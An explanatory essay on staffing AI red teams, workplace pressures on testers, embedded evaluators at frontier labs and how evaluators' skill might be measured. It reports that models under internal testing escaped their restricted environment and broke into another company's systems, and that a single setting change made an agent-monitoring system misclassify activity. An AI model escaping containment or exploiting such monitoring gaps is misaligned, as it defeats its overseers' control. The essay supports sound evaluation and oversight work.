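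Someone who thinks the skill is a craft would choose experienced red-teamers who have done well on several different models. These red-teamers would probably find a first failure sooner than anyone else. The hospital might still give one or two places to beginners, since the novices in Yu and colleagues' experiment had more varied ideas than the experts.

If access and tools matter most, the money should go to engineers who can run thousands of conversations and, if the developer allows it, search the training data. The choice of software also affects who else can contribute. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources, and found that over half of the evaluation tools used AI to score replies and none explicitly provided for people to score them. Teams without programmers could use only tools with ready-made interfaces, even when those tools suited their purpose badly. A team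 of nurses might therefore be unable to run the tests they had in mind. But a team made up only of engineers might collect thousands of transcripts without recognising the harmful advice in them.

A mixed team makes more sense than filling all six places with the same kind of person, which the evidence doesn't justify. Planting faults and checking whether the team finds them can show what it lacks. If the team misses a fault that is visible in the transcripts, it needs more people who know the subject, or more time to read. If the transcripts contain no sign of the fault, the team needs better questions, more persistence or more access.

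### What happens inside organisations

Organisations often staff their red teams with whoever is available. The 17 practitioners in Ren and colleagues' study came from 17 organisations, and their average age was 26. On one government project, six junior red-teamers tested a system that 17 senior engineers were defending. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns.

These teams usually started late. Eleven participants said that testing began after developers had built the software, and four said it sometimes came just before release. By then a serious finding was expensive to act on, and some managers didn't want one. On the fifth day of one exercise, a participant's boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another team found that it could get into a weather system's controls and pause its sensors. The team's leaders had at first liked some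 of its results, but they became furious and ordered it to stop. If a team under this kind of pressure reports no failures, the result may reflect pressure from managers more than the model's safety or the testers' skill.

Some organisations limited the search for failures from the start. One outside expert received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to test whether a government chatbot would repeat them. Passing this test would show only that the chatbot avoided those terms. An engineer at another company said the company aimed to be the second least compliant in its industry, because regulators would go after the worst offender.

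Inside knowledge also had a drawback. One participant said that red-teamers who knew how their colleagues had trained a model looked for weaknesses along the same lines and became less creative. Outsiders may ask questions that employees wouldn't think of, so an organisation has a reason to use both groups.

The work can also wear people down. Most of the companies offered no formal psychological support to employees who had to read or watch disturbing material. One participant said her managers had gradually replaced men with women in testing for AI-generated pornography, partly because they thought the work harmed the men's health. Automated tools gave little relief. Of the 15 people in the main part of the study, 11 had high hopes for such tools but didn't rely on the ones available, which they described as inaccurate or badly suited to their needs.

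Ren and colleagues recruited some participants through other participants, and all of them worked in one country, so these conditions may not be typical elsewhere. But the problems are relevant to any organisation that depends on testers' persistence, partly because testers who leave take their experience with them. Ren and colleagues recommend red-teaming throughout development, when changes are easier to make. An organisation can also have its testers report to someone who isn't responsible for the launch date, let them decline or rotate out of distressing work, and pay for counselling.

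### Who tests the leading models

Outside evaluators have mostly tested the leading companies' models through an external interface, often shortly before release. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer arrangement, in which independent evaluators usually work in the company's offices and have access to its internal systems, staff and documents. The paper argues that some risks are very hard to assess any other way.

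The case for embedded evaluators grew stronger in July 2026, when models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped their restricted environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that nobody could have caught this by testing the finished model, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

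METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, carried out the first embedded assessment in March. According to Charnock and colleagues, one METR employee spent three weeks trying to defeat the system that Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents, and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities. In one of them, changing a single setting made the system misclassify agents' activity, so the activity was much less likely to be monitored. METR thought this flaw would be far from obvious to anyone who didn't know Anthropic's infrastructure. This is a good example of what access can add, although the employee also had to think of looking there.

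Working on site does not guarantee useful access. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. They could not question the model involved, and there was so much material that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The arrangements have since grown. In October 2026, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, office space and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). METR will publish its own risk assessments, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic can't veto them but can require narrow redactions. Anthropic is also working with the consultancy Accenture, and each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this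 kind of work over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

Redactions can make evaluators' skill more important, because readers who can't examine the evidence have to trust the evaluators' judgement. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying the information could help other AI developers. METR disclosed the redactions, so readers at least know that they can't see much of the evidence behind the conclusions. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

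OpenAI announced four embedded assessors in November 2026: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a four-month investigation by a team of six into whether models try to subvert their own alignment or their developers' control. The team may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests, which should help show whether a good score on those tests means much. However, many AI safety researchers think the programme falls far short of what OpenAI had promised, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

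Governments also learn from people they haven't hired. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyse the 2026 Gray Swan dataset that Dziemian and colleagues describe, according to CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*. Contestants broke all 13 models at least once, and CAISI will use data from the contest to improve its security tests. Including many models in a contest also gives some indication of the contestants' skill. A low success rate against one model is stronger evidence that it is secure if the same group has often broken others.

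Some outside checks will soon be part of formal commitments or law. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, AI companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. Illinois law SB 315 requires large developers of advanced AI to have an independent audit every year. The law firm Morrison Foerster says this requirement starts in 2028.

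### Who checks the evaluators?

These arrangements specify much more about evaluators' access and independence than about their ability to find faults:

| Arrangement | What its published description asks of the evaluators |
|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Expertise in assessing advanced models and in how evaluations go wrong, and independence from the company |
| OpenAI's embedded assessors | Protocols on scope, security, disputes, talking to staff, conflicts of interest and publication |
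| Gray Swan's contest | Successful attacks, which are the contest's own measure of skill |
| White House accord | Independence |
| Illinois's annual audits | Independence, in the clause that requires the audit |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Independence and being "adequately qualified" |

The row on OpenAI is based on the section headings in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, none of which concerns the assessors' competence. Charnock and colleagues quote the wording of the Illinois law and the European code. The code comes closest to a legal standard of competence, and Anthropic says evaluators need expertise. But as these sources describe them, none of the arrangements requires evaluators to show what share of known faults they can find. Anthropic acknowledged in September 2026 that there were no standards even for what embedded evaluators should be able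 to access or how they should report findings.

Qualifications are not a good substitute for measuring testers' skill. CSET notes that people who design red-teaming exercises judge testers by their education, career, research and reputation, all of which are noisy signals. A doctorate in machine learning may help a tester interpret a model's internals without helping them notice that a reply in Korean sounds strange.

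The Illinois audits may not fill the gap either. The law requires developers to publish a framework, which must include how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. The annual audit checks whether they comply with the law. An auditor could therefore confirm that a company had hired outside testers as promised without finding out whether those testers were any good.

Licensing interrogators would be premature, because nobody has shown that one test predicts success across models and tasks. A licence might also exclude people with unusual ideas, and evaluators could learn to find the kinds of faults examiners tend to plant. Charnock and colleagues think there are relatively few qualified organisations, so a strict pass mark could leave companies with hardly anyone to hire.

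Disclosure would be an easier start. The companies and the evaluators could agree to report the team's detection rate on planted faults, its false-alarm rate and the date of the calibration with every clean result. Ideally, a neutral body would prepare the faulty models, since a developer might pick easy ones to make its evaluators look good. The evaluators would have to repeat the calibration as models change, perhaps once a year or whenever a new kind of model appears. Testing 30 models for 45 minutes each, 20 with planted faults and ten without, would take a team away from real evaluations for about three working days.
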